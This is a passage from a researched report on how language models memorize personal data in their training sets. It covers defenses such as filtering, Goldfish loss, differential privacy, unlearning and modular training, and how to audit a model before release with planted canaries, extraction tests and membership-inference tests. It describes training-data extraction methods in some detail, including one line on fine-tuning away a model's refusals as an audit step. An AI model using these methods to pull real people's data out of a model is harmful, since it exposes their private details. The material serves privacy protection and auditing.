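Memorization also depends on what else is in the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on emails, some of which contained invented four-digit codes. When some of these emails appeared twice and others up to 64 times, the model could reproduce many of the codes that appeared only four times, and even codes that appeared twice left a detectable trace. When all of these emails appeared just twice, the codes left no detectable trace. As in *Hubble*, timing also mattered. A few appearances very late in training could leave a stronger trace than many earlier ones.

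Developers also repeat text on purpose. Google sampled some documents up to seven times for Gemma 2's training mixture to give better sources more weight. The Swiss team used its highest-rated code twice in the last stage of training. A developer can reasonably repeat encyclopedia articles, but should first check that the sources it favors contain few personal details.

### Filtering personal data

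Removing duplicates still leaves one copy of each phone number. The Apertus developers used text patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. These patterns need little computing power, even on hundreds of terabytes of text, but they can't detect a name or a remark about someone's illness. The developers also left mathematics and code unfiltered because the patterns produced too many false alarms there. This is a significant gap, since Rabin and colleagues recovered phone numbers and secret keys from this kind of data.

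The Swiss team also removed all pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The method protects a newspaper that runs its own site better than it protects a person whose address appears on a site run by someone else.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that marks personal details in text. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reported that people can use it on AI training data. The model covers eight categories: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Because it uses the surrounding words, it can often distinguish a private person's details from information meant to be public.

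OpenAI reports that the filter found 98.08 percent of the personal details in a corrected version of a standard test, and that 96.79 percent of what it marked was correct. Training datasets are so large that even this low miss rate could leave many personal details in place. If the filter missed the same share of the 12.6 million email addresses that Subramani and colleagues estimated are in the Pile, about 240,000 would remain.

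The filter may do much worse on unfamiliar material. On one specialized dataset, a score that accounts for both kinds of error rose from 54 to 96 percent after OpenAI fine-tuned the filter on a small number of examples. A hospital should therefore adapt the filter to its own records and have people check a sample, as OpenAI recommends for medical text. Running the filter takes little computing. It uses only 50 million weights for each token, so by the usual rules of thumb, running it over 15 trillion tokens would take about 0.02 percent of the computing needed to train a 70-billion-weight model on them.

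Incomplete filtering can increase memorization. In conversations used for fine-tuning, the model typically learns to predict the assistant's reply but not the user's message. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that when a code appeared in both, the model mostly learned to copy it from the message and memorized very little. When they redacted the code from the message but left it in the reply, the model had to learn the code itself and could often reproduce it later. Developers who filter chat logs therefore need to filter both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

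### Leaving some tokens out of training

Ordinary training rewards the model for predicting every token in a document. Goldfish loss, a changed version of the training objective, skips some of them:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t=1}^{n}G_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

G_t is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones but is not trained to predict them. When someone tries to extract the passage, the model has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can make the rest of the output diverge from the passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which the chance of reproducing 16 tokens falls from 98.41 to 75.26 percent. The difference grows with the length of the passage.

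If the skipped tokens were chosen at random each time, the model would learn on the second reading what it missed on the first. Apertus's training program decided whether to skip each token using a hash of the 50 tokens before it, so it skipped the same tokens every time a passage was repeated. It skipped about 2 percent of tokens overall.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared this method with ordinary training on models of up to eight billion weights. The test gave each model 50 tokens of a book and scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the next 500 it reproduced in the right order. After 128 repetitions in training, the ordinary eight-billion-weight model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The Goldfish models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general tests.

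The Swiss developers then used it on Apertus, whose largest model has 70 billion weights. They planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times and found average scores of about 0.18, the same as for books the model had never seen. The model sometimes repeated itself when it always chose the most likely token, which could have hidden memorization, but scores were just as low with ordinary sampling.

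The model trained with Goldfish loss still reproduced 22 of 10,672 planted passages with a score of at least 0.7, all from famous works such as the Bible, the US Constitution and Shakespeare's plays. These works also appeared elsewhere in the training data with different line breaks or spacing. A single changed token changes which tokens Goldfish loss skips, so the model could learn from one version what it missed in another. The same can happen with a bestselling novel that circulates in several editions, so developers who use Goldfish loss still need to remove near-duplicates.

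Goldfish loss is also better suited to books than to personal details. If 2 percent of tokens are skipped at random positions, a 500-token passage has about ten gaps, but a ten-token phone number has none about 82 percent of the time. The developer could skip more tokens, but the model would then learn less from each document. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports tests that skipped half of all tokens when training models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Memorization fell to roughly the level of text the models hadn't trained on in the experiment. It rose slightly on the largest model, probably because that model had already memorized the Wikipedia pages in its original training, which goldfish loss can't undo.

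### What differential privacy guarantees

A developer can test filters and Goldfish loss only against attacks it knows about. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds for every attack. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set O of models that training might produce:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

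Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record barely changes the likelihood of each outcome. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits that change, and a smaller value sets a stricter limit. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which developers usually set far below one divided by the number of records.

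Suppose someone thinks the odds that a woman's letter was in the training data are 1 to 99. If the model was trained with differential privacy at an ε of 2, and ignoring δ, nothing they do with the model can multiply those odds by more than e², or about 7.4, so they end up at most about 7 percent sure. But if the letter appeared five times, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which allows near certainty.

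| Copies of the letter | Odds can rise by a factor of at most | A 1 percent suspicion can become at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 36% |
| 3 | 403 | 80% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that training on a repeated record improves a model's score on that record, on average, by less than the limit found by multiplying ε by the number of copies. Still, a developer can't guarantee much protection for a letter that appears five times in the training data.

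Differential privacy suits open releases because its guarantee covers the weights themselves. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no later computation can weaken it without using the private data again. The guarantee therefore still applies however many samples an attacker takes, and even if they fine-tune the model or use a method invented years later. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that protecting the weights is excessive for a service that shows users only outputs, but a developer who publishes the weights needs that protection.

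### How clipping and noise provide it

The usual method changes each step of training. The program draws a random batch B of records and calculates separately how each record i would change the weights. This change is the record's gradient, g_i. The program shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, which is called clipping, then adds up the results and mixes in random noise:

$$\tilde g=\sum_{i\in B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

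𝒩 is the noise, and σ sets its strength relative to C. Clipping is necessary because an unusual record could otherwise change the weights by more than the noise could mask. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of records share, such as a rule of grammar, because their small effects on the weights add up, while the noise mostly masks one person's phone number. Each step reveals a little about the data, and the developer adds up these amounts over the whole run to get the final ε.

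Calculating a separate gradient for every record takes much more time and memory than ordinary training. The software can also differ from the algorithm that the privacy proof describes. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that many programs divide the noisy total by the batch size, a step the usual proof leaves out. If the number of records in the batch affects the result, the result can reveal whether a particular record was included. They tested four implementations on small image datasets, and all four leaked more than the standard calculation allows. They didn't test a large language model, but a developer that publishes an ε should check that the proof covers the program it ran.

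### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to each training sequence of 1,024 tokens, or nearly 800 words. A sequence may be part of a long document or several short ones packed together.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a whole person. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), adds that repeated copies of a document count as separate records. Since the training mixture included some documents seven times, the last row of the table applies to them. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data together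 would be better where the developer knows which data belongs to whom. A hospital usually knows this, but nobody has such a list for scraped web pages.

Google ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when it allowed up to 10 percent of the text to differ. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that randomly chosen passages were too easy a test, since most appear only once, so they tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. It completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture without differential privacy. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

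This is consistent with Google's guarantee, which offers little protection for text that appears five times. It is also an imprecise measurement of memorization. Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data, so outsiders can't confirm that it includes these passages. Diwan and colleagues also had no comparison set of similar unseen text, which Cooper and colleagues consider necessary for separating memorization from good guessing. But some of the model's answers are hard to explain as guesses. In one, it supplied the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is effectively random.

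Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 prompts, such as "Email address of Mark is", to VaultGemma and twice got details of real people. This is weaker evidence, because both results could be coincidences.

The performance loss is large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
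|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says that privately trained models now perform like ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training also needs very large batches, because the same amount of noise distorts the result less when it is spread over more records. VaultGemma trained on about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps, or some 53 trillion tokens in total. That is over three times as many as Apertus 70B used, though VaultGemma is one-seventieth the size.

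Private training also makes a model more likely to state falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although the source articles were written after OpenAI trained it. The noise added during private training spreads probability over more possible next words, so the model often makes something up when it hasn't learned a fact.

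### Private models since VaultGemma

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google presented it as its production-scale example in June 2026 (Sinha, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*), and Ramesh and colleagues used it to represent private pre-training that September. The best open models are hundreds of times larger, so developers can't yet realistically train a competitive general model entirely this way.

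Differential privacy is more practical for fine-tuning. A hospital, for example, could start from an ordinary open model and apply differential privacy only while training it on patient records. This protects the patients but not the people in the original web data, and the VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

Private fine-tuning might also teach the hospital's model little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model from before 2022, on articles about recent AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8 percent with an ε of 16. With an ε of 8, the share was 31.6 percent, no better than before fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning still helped slightly on science articles, where the model already knew some of the background. It is therefore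 more promising for teaching a model the style of a discharge letter than for teaching it new medical facts.

### Removing one person's data after training

If these measures fail, or someone objects to the use of their data just before release, the developer may have to remove a record from a finished model. The developer can't simply subtract the record's effect, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. One early document therefore slightly changes everything the model learns afterwards.

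Exact removal means retraining the model without the record. The developer can then prove the removal by showing the training data, but a single request takes as much computation as the original training, which for Apertus used up to 4,096 processors. A developer could hold requests until it trains the next version, which is probably the most anyone can expect for a large model, but the current version would then be published with the record still in it. The developer also has to find every copy of the record, since deleting a woman's address from one web page achieves little if three other pages have it.

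Approximate unlearning takes far less compute than retraining the model without the record, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. The ideal test would compare the result with that retrained model, which the developer was trying to avoid training. Prompting shows only that certain prompts fail to extract the record, and small changes to the weights may bring it back, as they did for some passages in Duan and colleagues' tests. Checking whether the model still gives the record an unusually high probability isn't conclusive either. Che and colleagues construct a case in which an attacker can fully extract a record that no such check detects.

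If a developer corrects a model after releasing it, people can compare the new version with the old one. The difference comes largely from the removal, so a search like Morris and colleagues' could help someone work out what the developer removed. An approximate fix is therefore safest before the first release, when outsiders have no earlier version to compare.

### Keeping contributors' data in separate modules

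Removing data is much easier if the developer has kept it separate from the beginning. Ai2's FlexOlmo does this with a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of several modules. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) describes a process that starts with a model trained on public data. Each contributor copies this model and trains one new module on its own private data, with the public part frozen so that all the modules remain compatible. The developer then combines the modules without seeing the private data.

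Only one module learns from each contributor's data, so deleting that module removes the data completely, without retraining. This design seems to sacrifice little performance. Shi and colleagues simulated private contributors with seven collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. The combined model did 41 percent better than the public model on average across 31 tests, and it beat a standard mixture of experts that used the same amount of computing and had access to all the data at once.

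The guarantee applies only to a whole collection, so if one patient objects, the hospital has to withdraw its entire module or retrain it, though retraining a module takes less compute than retraining the model. Nobody can remove data from the shared public part this way. Modules also don't prevent memorization. A published module may leak its contributor's records as easily as any other weights, and perhaps more easily, since an attacker can compare it with the public model it started from. A contributor can reduce that risk by training its module with differential privacy.

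For an open release, the main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to publish everything. It could let anyone download the public model and the code module but keep the hospital's module on a server, where it can still limit queries or withdraw the module later.

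## How a pre-release extraction audit would work

Developers cannot take back published weights, so an audit has to find extractable data before release. Preparation has to start before training, because afterward it is too late to plant test records in the training data or randomly hold out comparable records. A developer who waits until a model is finished to ask whether it is safe to publish may have to retrain it or restrict access to it.

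The EDPB calls for testing but, as Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out, doesn't explain how to design a test or how far to rely on the result. A thorough audit of a language model would go roughly in this order:

1. State who will receive the model and what an attacker could know and do.
2. Choose the real records whose exposure would do the most harm.
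3. Plant invented records in the training data and keep similar ones out.
4. After training, run extraction and membership tests with full access to the weights.
5. Repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model.
6. Run the same tests on text the model never saw.
7. Report the worst cases as well as the averages.
8. Decide whether to publish, using criteria set before the tests.

### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

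Brännvall and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE, distinguish three kinds of evidence that a model doesn't expose people in its training data. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, that limits what any attacker can learn. Empirical evidence comes from attacking the model. Indirect evidence includes documentation of how the developer built it and simple indicators of risk, such as the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data.

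Indirect evidence takes little effort to gather, but it is better at suggesting a leak than at ruling one out. A large performance gap shows that a model has retained details of its training records, but a small gap doesn't show that it hasn't. GPT-2's gap was small, and Carlini and colleagues still extracted people's contact details from the model. A large training set doesn't rule out a leak either. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports that models trained on larger datasets expose individual records less, but that removing the risk this way would take impractically large datasets.

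Formal and empirical evidence work well together because a formal guarantee sets an upper limit on leakage and a successful attack sets a lower one. If an attacker learns more than the stated ε allows, the guarantee is faulty because the software or the calculation contains an error, possibly of the kind that Wang and colleagues found in programs for private training. Most open-weight language models have no formal guarantee, so their developers depend mainly on attacks.

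### The attacker and the sensitive records

Anyone can obtain an openly released model, so the auditor should assume an attacker who has the weights, can take unlimited samples, can fine-tune the model, and may know the text around the secret. The attacker doesn't need to be an expert, because under the EDPB's draft guidelines a method counts even if the recipient would have to hire someone to carry it out.

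Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing against a stronger attacker than the developer expects, for example one who knows all the training data except the target record. If that attacker fails with the best available method, attackers who know less will fail too. This gives some margin for error, but only against attackers with more knowledge or resources than expected. It may not cover a better method invented after the release.

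The auditor needs at least two samples of real records, a random one to estimate the overall leak and another of the few people at greatest risk, whom a random sample can easily miss. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which an attack identified 4 percent of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of other records. At the same error rate, the attack identified the most exposed record 99.9 percent of the time.

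The second sample should therefore consist of records that are especially likely to leak or would do unusual harm if they did. Good candidates are home addresses, medical notes and passwords, particularly those that appear more than once in the training data or appear late in training. The results for this sample don't apply to the whole dataset, so the auditor has to report them separately.

If the developer has already used a filter to remove phone numbers, most that remain are ones the filter missed, so running it again won't find them. Someone has to read a random sample of documents or use a different detection method.

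The auditor should fix the attacks, measurements and pass threshold before seeing any results. An auditor who tries many attacks and thresholds and then chooses which to report can make almost any model look safe.

### Canaries

A canary is an invented record that testers plant in training data to measure how much the trained model leaks. Carlini and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2019. The tester writes a set of canaries, adds a randomly chosen half to the training data and holds out the rest. Because the split is random, a clear difference in how the model responds to the two halves must come from training.

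A good canary is hard to design. If it is too ordinary, the model can predict parts of it without having memorized it. A string of random tokens avoids this problem, but it looks nothing like a real email, and a model may fail to learn it during light fine-tuning.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (June 2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google proposed having a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. These canaries still resemble emails but are odd enough to stand out. To test them, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries in the training data and 3,000 held out. They repeated the test with other kinds of canary, including random tokens, real emails and a template filled with fake personal details.

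The new canaries leaked more than the others in both extraction and membership tests. Extraction worked best at temperatures that produced moderately strange text, and membership inference at temperatures that produced very strange text, so an audit should include both kinds of text. In some experiments with differentially private training, only the new canaries gave a significant signal. A tester who used just the older kinds could have concluded that those models leaked almost nothing.

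The person writing these canaries needs to know only the general format of the private data, and can read and repeat the canaries without exposing anyone. Planting some canaries once and others 3, 10 or 30 times shows how quickly the risk grows with repetition. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting them in the model that the developer will release, which also saves the cost of training a second one.

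But canaries take up space in the training data. In the Google experiment, ten copies of each canary replaced 6.4 percent of the emails. The researchers used so many to get statistically clear results, and suggest that a developer might use fewer to protect the model's quality.

The tester also has to decide when to add the canaries. Canaries added before the privacy filters run test the filters and the training together. But if the filters delete a fake phone number, the tester can't tell whether the model would have memorized it, so some canaries have to be added after filtering to measure memorization.

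### Extraction and membership tests

After training, the auditor can use the canaries to test the model in two ways. In Mitchell and colleagues' extraction test, the model receives the first 50 tokens of a canary and has to produce the next 10. The researchers count the planted canaries that it completes with at most a few errors. To exclude successes that come from good guessing, they then subtract the number of held-out canaries that it completes to the same standard.

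Their membership test gives each canary c a score:

$$s(c)=\log P(c\mid\theta_{\text{after}})-\log P(c\mid\theta_{\text{before}})$$

Here P is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and θ stands for its weights before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the value from before fine-tuning keeps text that was always easy to predict from scoring high. If planted canaries score clearly higher than held-out ones, the scores reveal which records the model was trained on.

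The auditor should run the same tests on the real records and calculate an extraction probability for each. Varying the prompts and testing every checkpoint the developer plans to publish would also help, because More and colleagues roughly doubled the extraction rate by combining attacks.

Full access to the weights makes these tests faster and more precise, though the best-established membership attacks use only a model's outputs. Attacks on the weights are less developed, but researchers have reconstructed a significant part of some classifiers' training data from the weights, so a membership test doesn't cover everything a release exposes.

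Stronger membership tests compare the model with reference models, which the tester trains on similar data, some with the record in question and some without it. The number of reference models can greatly affect the result. In one of Brännvall's studies of image models, a test with 64 reference models identified 12.9 percent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 percent of records that weren't in the training data. With eight reference models, it identified 9.2 or 2.7 percent of training records, depending on a statistical setting.

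A standard method can also perform badly on text. The likelihood ratio attack, one of the best membership tests for image models, normally reduces each record to a single number, the model's overall error. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) that this discards useful information, because the errors on neighboring tokens are related. When they included those relationships, they found up to 87.5 times as much memorization with no significant extra computing. A developer using the ordinary version could have released the model believing that it leaked very little.

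Che and colleagues found that some memorization audits miss certain kinds of leakage, which is another reason to use several types of test.

The auditor then has to fine-tune the model and test it again, because people who download it can also fine-tune it and may recover training text that seemed lost. The auditor should try both fine-tuning to remove refusals and fine-tuning on public text similar to the sensitive records. The fine-tuning data must not contain those records, or the test will measure what the model learned from the fine-tuning.

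### Controls on unseen text

A random half of the canaries, kept out of training, makes a good control group. A control group for real records is harder to find unless the developer set some records aside at random before training. Auditors who arrive later often use newer text that the model can't have seen, but this can lead them to find a leak where there is none.

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) use books to illustrate the problem in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*. Suppose the training set contains books from before 2020 and the control group contains books from after 2023. Someone could sort the two groups by vocabulary and topic without using the model, so a test that sorts them successfully doesn't prove that the model leaked anything. Published test collections have had this problem. According to Brännvall and colleagues, Das and colleagues examined eight of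 them and found that a method that ignored the model did better than the membership attacks being evaluated.

Cebere and colleagues propose a correction that lets people audit a finished model without retraining it. A separate program first estimates, from the text alone, how likely each passage is to belong to the training set. The auditor then discounts correct guesses about membership that the text alone could explain. The remaining correct guesses give a lower limit on how much the model itself leaks.

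A test of this method used a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, with generated text as the control group. It measured the leak on a scale called μ, where zero means no leak and higher values mean that an attacker can more easily tell whether a record was in the training data.

| Passes through the training data | μ without correction | μ with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
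| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

Each corrected range covers six ways of estimating the difference between the two groups. The leak grew with further training, as expected, but the uncorrected test made it look at least twice as large at every stage.

The correction can't help if the two groups are too different. Cebere and colleagues give the example of the Enron and spam-filtering emails that Hayes and colleagues compared in their study of Pythia. Programs given only the emails could tell the two collections apart almost perfectly, and after correction the lower limit on the leak fell to zero. This doesn't undo Hayes and colleagues' main result, because reproducing an Enron email word for word is strong evidence of memorization with any control group. But the difference between the collections makes the spam emails a doubtful guide to how many Enron emails a model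 could reproduce by chance.

A control group can also be too similar to the training data. If the developer splits an email archive at random, a message may end up in the training set while a reply quoting it ends up in the control group. The model then does well on both, which hides the memorization. The auditor should keep related records on the same side of the split.

### How much a clean result proves

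Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 people at random from a training set of 10 million, attacks one record for each person and extracts nothing. If the attack would succeed on a share q of all the records, the chance of no successes in 3,000 attempts is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-q)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

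Even if no extraction attempt succeeds, the true rate could therefore still be about 0.1 percent, or 10,000 exposed people. In general, if N tests produce no successes, the true rate could still be about 3/N.

The calculation covers only the attacks that the auditor tried. If a better attack would expose twice as many people, the limit doubles.

| Records tested, no successes | Highest plausible rate | People out of 10 million | People, if a better attack finds twice as many |
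|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 200 |

Membership tests are harder to interpret because they raise false alarms. Brännvall and colleagues work through a test of 1,000 training records that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. One flag is likely even if nothing leaks, so four or more would be needed for convincing evidence of a leak. The test would reliably detect a leak only if at least about seven of the 1,000 records leaked, or 68 if the attack recognizes only one in ten leaking records.

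A developer can avoid the sampling problem by testing every sensitive record it can find. By the usual rule of thumb, scoring a record takes about a third as much computing as training on it once, and most of the training data isn't sensitive. Subramani and colleagues estimated that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses. Scoring each one with 100 tokens of context would mean processing about 1.3 billion tokens, very little by the standards of a modern training run. The developer would still not know whether records it had failed to find could be extracted, or whether attacks it hadn't tried would work.

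### Treating the test as a measurement

Brännvall and colleagues argue that a test of whether people can be re-identified is a measurement, and that its report should include three things that laboratories routinely state:

- **Detection limit:** the smallest leak that the test would reliably find.
- **Bias:** whether the test systematically gives results that are too high or too low, for example because the sample leaves out unusual people.
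- **Uncertainty:** how much the result could vary by chance.

Without the detection limit, readers can't tell whether "we found no leak" means that the model is safe or that the test was weak. Regulators in other fields don't accept this ambiguity. EU rules, for example, require laboratories that screen meat for drug residues to use a method that wrongly passes at most 5 percent of samples containing a residue at the level it is supposed to detect.

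To establish these figures, someone has to try the test on cases where the answer is already known before anyone relies on it. Anonymeter's developers did this for their tool, which tests synthetic data. They copied a known share of the original records into the data and checked whether the measured risk rose to match. It mostly did, but one of their three attacks failed the check on two datasets.

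A laboratory can validate a water test once on standard samples because water samples behave much alike. That isn't enough for an extraction attack, which may work on one model and fail on another with different data or training settings. Canaries partly solve this problem because they let the auditor test the attack on known cases in the model that the developer wants to release. If the attack can't find canaries that the model saw ten times, its failure to find real phone numbers is little evidence that they can't be extracted. The auditor still has to assume that real records behave like the canaries.

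When Brännvall and colleagues made this argument in November 2026, they knew of no shared set of reference cases and no official body that checked privacy tests. Their paper takes a position and doesn't evaluate any test methods. The basic demand is still reasonable and doesn't require new institutions, since any auditor can already report the sample size, the false alarm rate and the share of canaries found.

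### The report and the decision

The audit report should let a reader judge the result without repeating the test, because the developer may later delete the training data. It should describe the assumed attacker, the plan made before testing, who ran the tests, and how they chose the records. The results should include the control group. They should also include the most exposed records, because an average over a million records is almost no help if a woman later asks whether the model has memorized her address.

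Brännvall and colleagues describe a cautious approach that compares the highest plausible rate, instead of the measured one, with the pass mark. In the example with 3,000 people, the developer would judge the model as if it exposed 0.1 percent of people, even though the measured rate was zero. This approach rejects some safe models, but that is reasonable because nobody can withdraw the weights after release, especially if the records are medical.

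Someone has to set the pass mark by deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable, because statistics can't determine it. The EDPB requires an insignificant likelihood of extraction for every person, and no test of a random sample can establish that. Whoever sets the pass mark should write the number down before the model is finished, so that a desire to defend the model doesn't influence the choice.

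If the model fails the audit, the developer can remove the exposed records from the training data and retrain it. The developer then has to repeat the whole audit, because removing some people's records can expose other people's. The audit report should describe each failed round, so that readers know how many attempts there have been.

According to a decision chart from CNIL (2026), instead of retraining the model, the developer can treat it as subject to data protection law and reduce the risk of extraction, or offer it only inside a protected system.

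### PANAME, Findata and SACRO-ML

France has the most direct official project for testing models this way. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced that CNIL and its partners are building a software library to test whether people can extract personal data from AI models. The partners are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise office PEReN and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria.

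CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, explains that companies rarely use existing methods because the research is scattered, academic code takes a lot of work to adapt, and no common standard exists. The partners held a workshop for testers in April 2026 and planned to publish the library that autumn, with all or part of it open source. A shared library would make results easier to compare. The partners would also need to publish how well each test detects known leaks to make the results easier to trust.

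The call also addresses the legal difficulty that extracting personal data in a test is itself a use of personal data. CNIL considers that the PANAME tests can count as scientific research. Participants must have obtained their models and data lawfully, and they must restrict access, keep records and not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

Organizations that hold health data already review models before letting researchers take them away. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health and social data, has a form with 28 questions about the model, its training data and its intended use. According to Brännvall and colleagues, only one question asks whether anyone has tested the model against attacks. Findata then assesses the risk itself. The form is an easy way to identify models that need closer attention, but the answers are indirect evidence and can't show that a language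 model has memorized nothing.

SACRO-ML, a set of open-source tools, warns researchers before training about settings that often lead to leaks. After training, it runs membership attacks, which try to infer whether a record was in the training data, and attacks that try to infer a person's characteristics. One deliberately unrealistic attack learns from records whose membership is already known, which gives a rough idea of what a very well-informed attacker could do. The paper describing the tools doesn't report confidence intervals for their results, so a user could easily read too much into a low score.

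Other health data platforms are similarly cautious. Eastern England SDE (2026), a secure environment for health research, has a written procedure for assessing a model's privacy risks before export. Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* describes a risk index for models, a plan to use SACRO's attacks, and a decision to reduce the need to export models as far as possible. Vivli, which shares clinical trial data, lets researchers export only traditional models such as lasso regression, and only if the training data cannot be linked back to patients. This rule excludes all language models. These institutions usually consider whether to give a model to a particular researcher, which is less risky than publishing it.

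### Who should run the audit

The developer can run the best tests because it has the training data, computing power and staff, but it also has a product to release. Brännvall and colleagues cite Buscemi and colleagues' warning that a company that chooses its own tests can make a model look good by leaving some out. Banks face a similar problem with their risk models, and US supervisors expect people with enough independence to challenge those models. An AI company could have a separate internal team run the audit, but outsiders would still have to trust it.

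An independent auditor needs more than the weights to run the steps above. The auditor has to add canaries before training, set real records aside, search the training data for duplicates, and test every version the developer will publish. The developer doesn't have to hand over the data, because the auditor can work inside the developer's secure system and take away only the results.

The developer must not be able to rig the test. Cebere and colleagues point out that if a developer knows in advance which records will serve as the control group, it can train on them and erase the difference that the test measures. It could also delete the planted canaries, which would make the model seem to have memorized nothing. The auditor should therefore keep the control group secret until training ends and check the training logs to confirm that the model was trained on the canaries.

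Regulators could do this work themselves in some cases. By August 2027, every EU country must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies develop and test systems under official supervision. Brännvall and colleagues suggest a company and an authority could agree on a test plan in a sandbox before anyone sees the results. But the EU's sandbox rules don't require such a plan, and it isn't settled whether a company may use personal data there to test for anonymity.

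The compute an audit needs depends mostly on the reference models. A test with 64 of them requires training 64 extra models, which is often impractical for large language models. Rossi and colleagues used 484, but for a version of Pythia with only one billion weights. Simpler membership attacks need little compute, but Duan and colleagues found that five of them did hardly better than guessing on pre-training data in most settings. Developers of larger models therefore often have to rely mainly on canaries and direct extraction.

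A small company that fine-tunes an existing model can afford to add canaries to a training run it was already going to pay for, and to score the sensitive records afterwards. Staff time and expertise may be the greater burden. PANAME's form includes questions about how many working days volunteers can spare and what would prevent them from supplying reference models, so the partners should learn which tests small organizations can realistically run.

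A small company that builds on an open-weight model can usually audit only the data it added, because the model's developer hasn't published the rest of the training data. The developer should therefore publish an audit report that later users can rely on, instead of leaving thousands of them to attempt the same test without the data.

Exempting small developers altogether would be a mistake, because the harm depends more on the data than on the size of the company. A five-person firm that publishes a model trained on therapy notes could hurt people more than a large company that publishes one trained on open-source code. It would be better to limit the burden by matching the depth of the audit to the sensitivity of the records, and by having public bodies pay to validate the tests that everyone uses.

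## What developers test and disclose when they release weights

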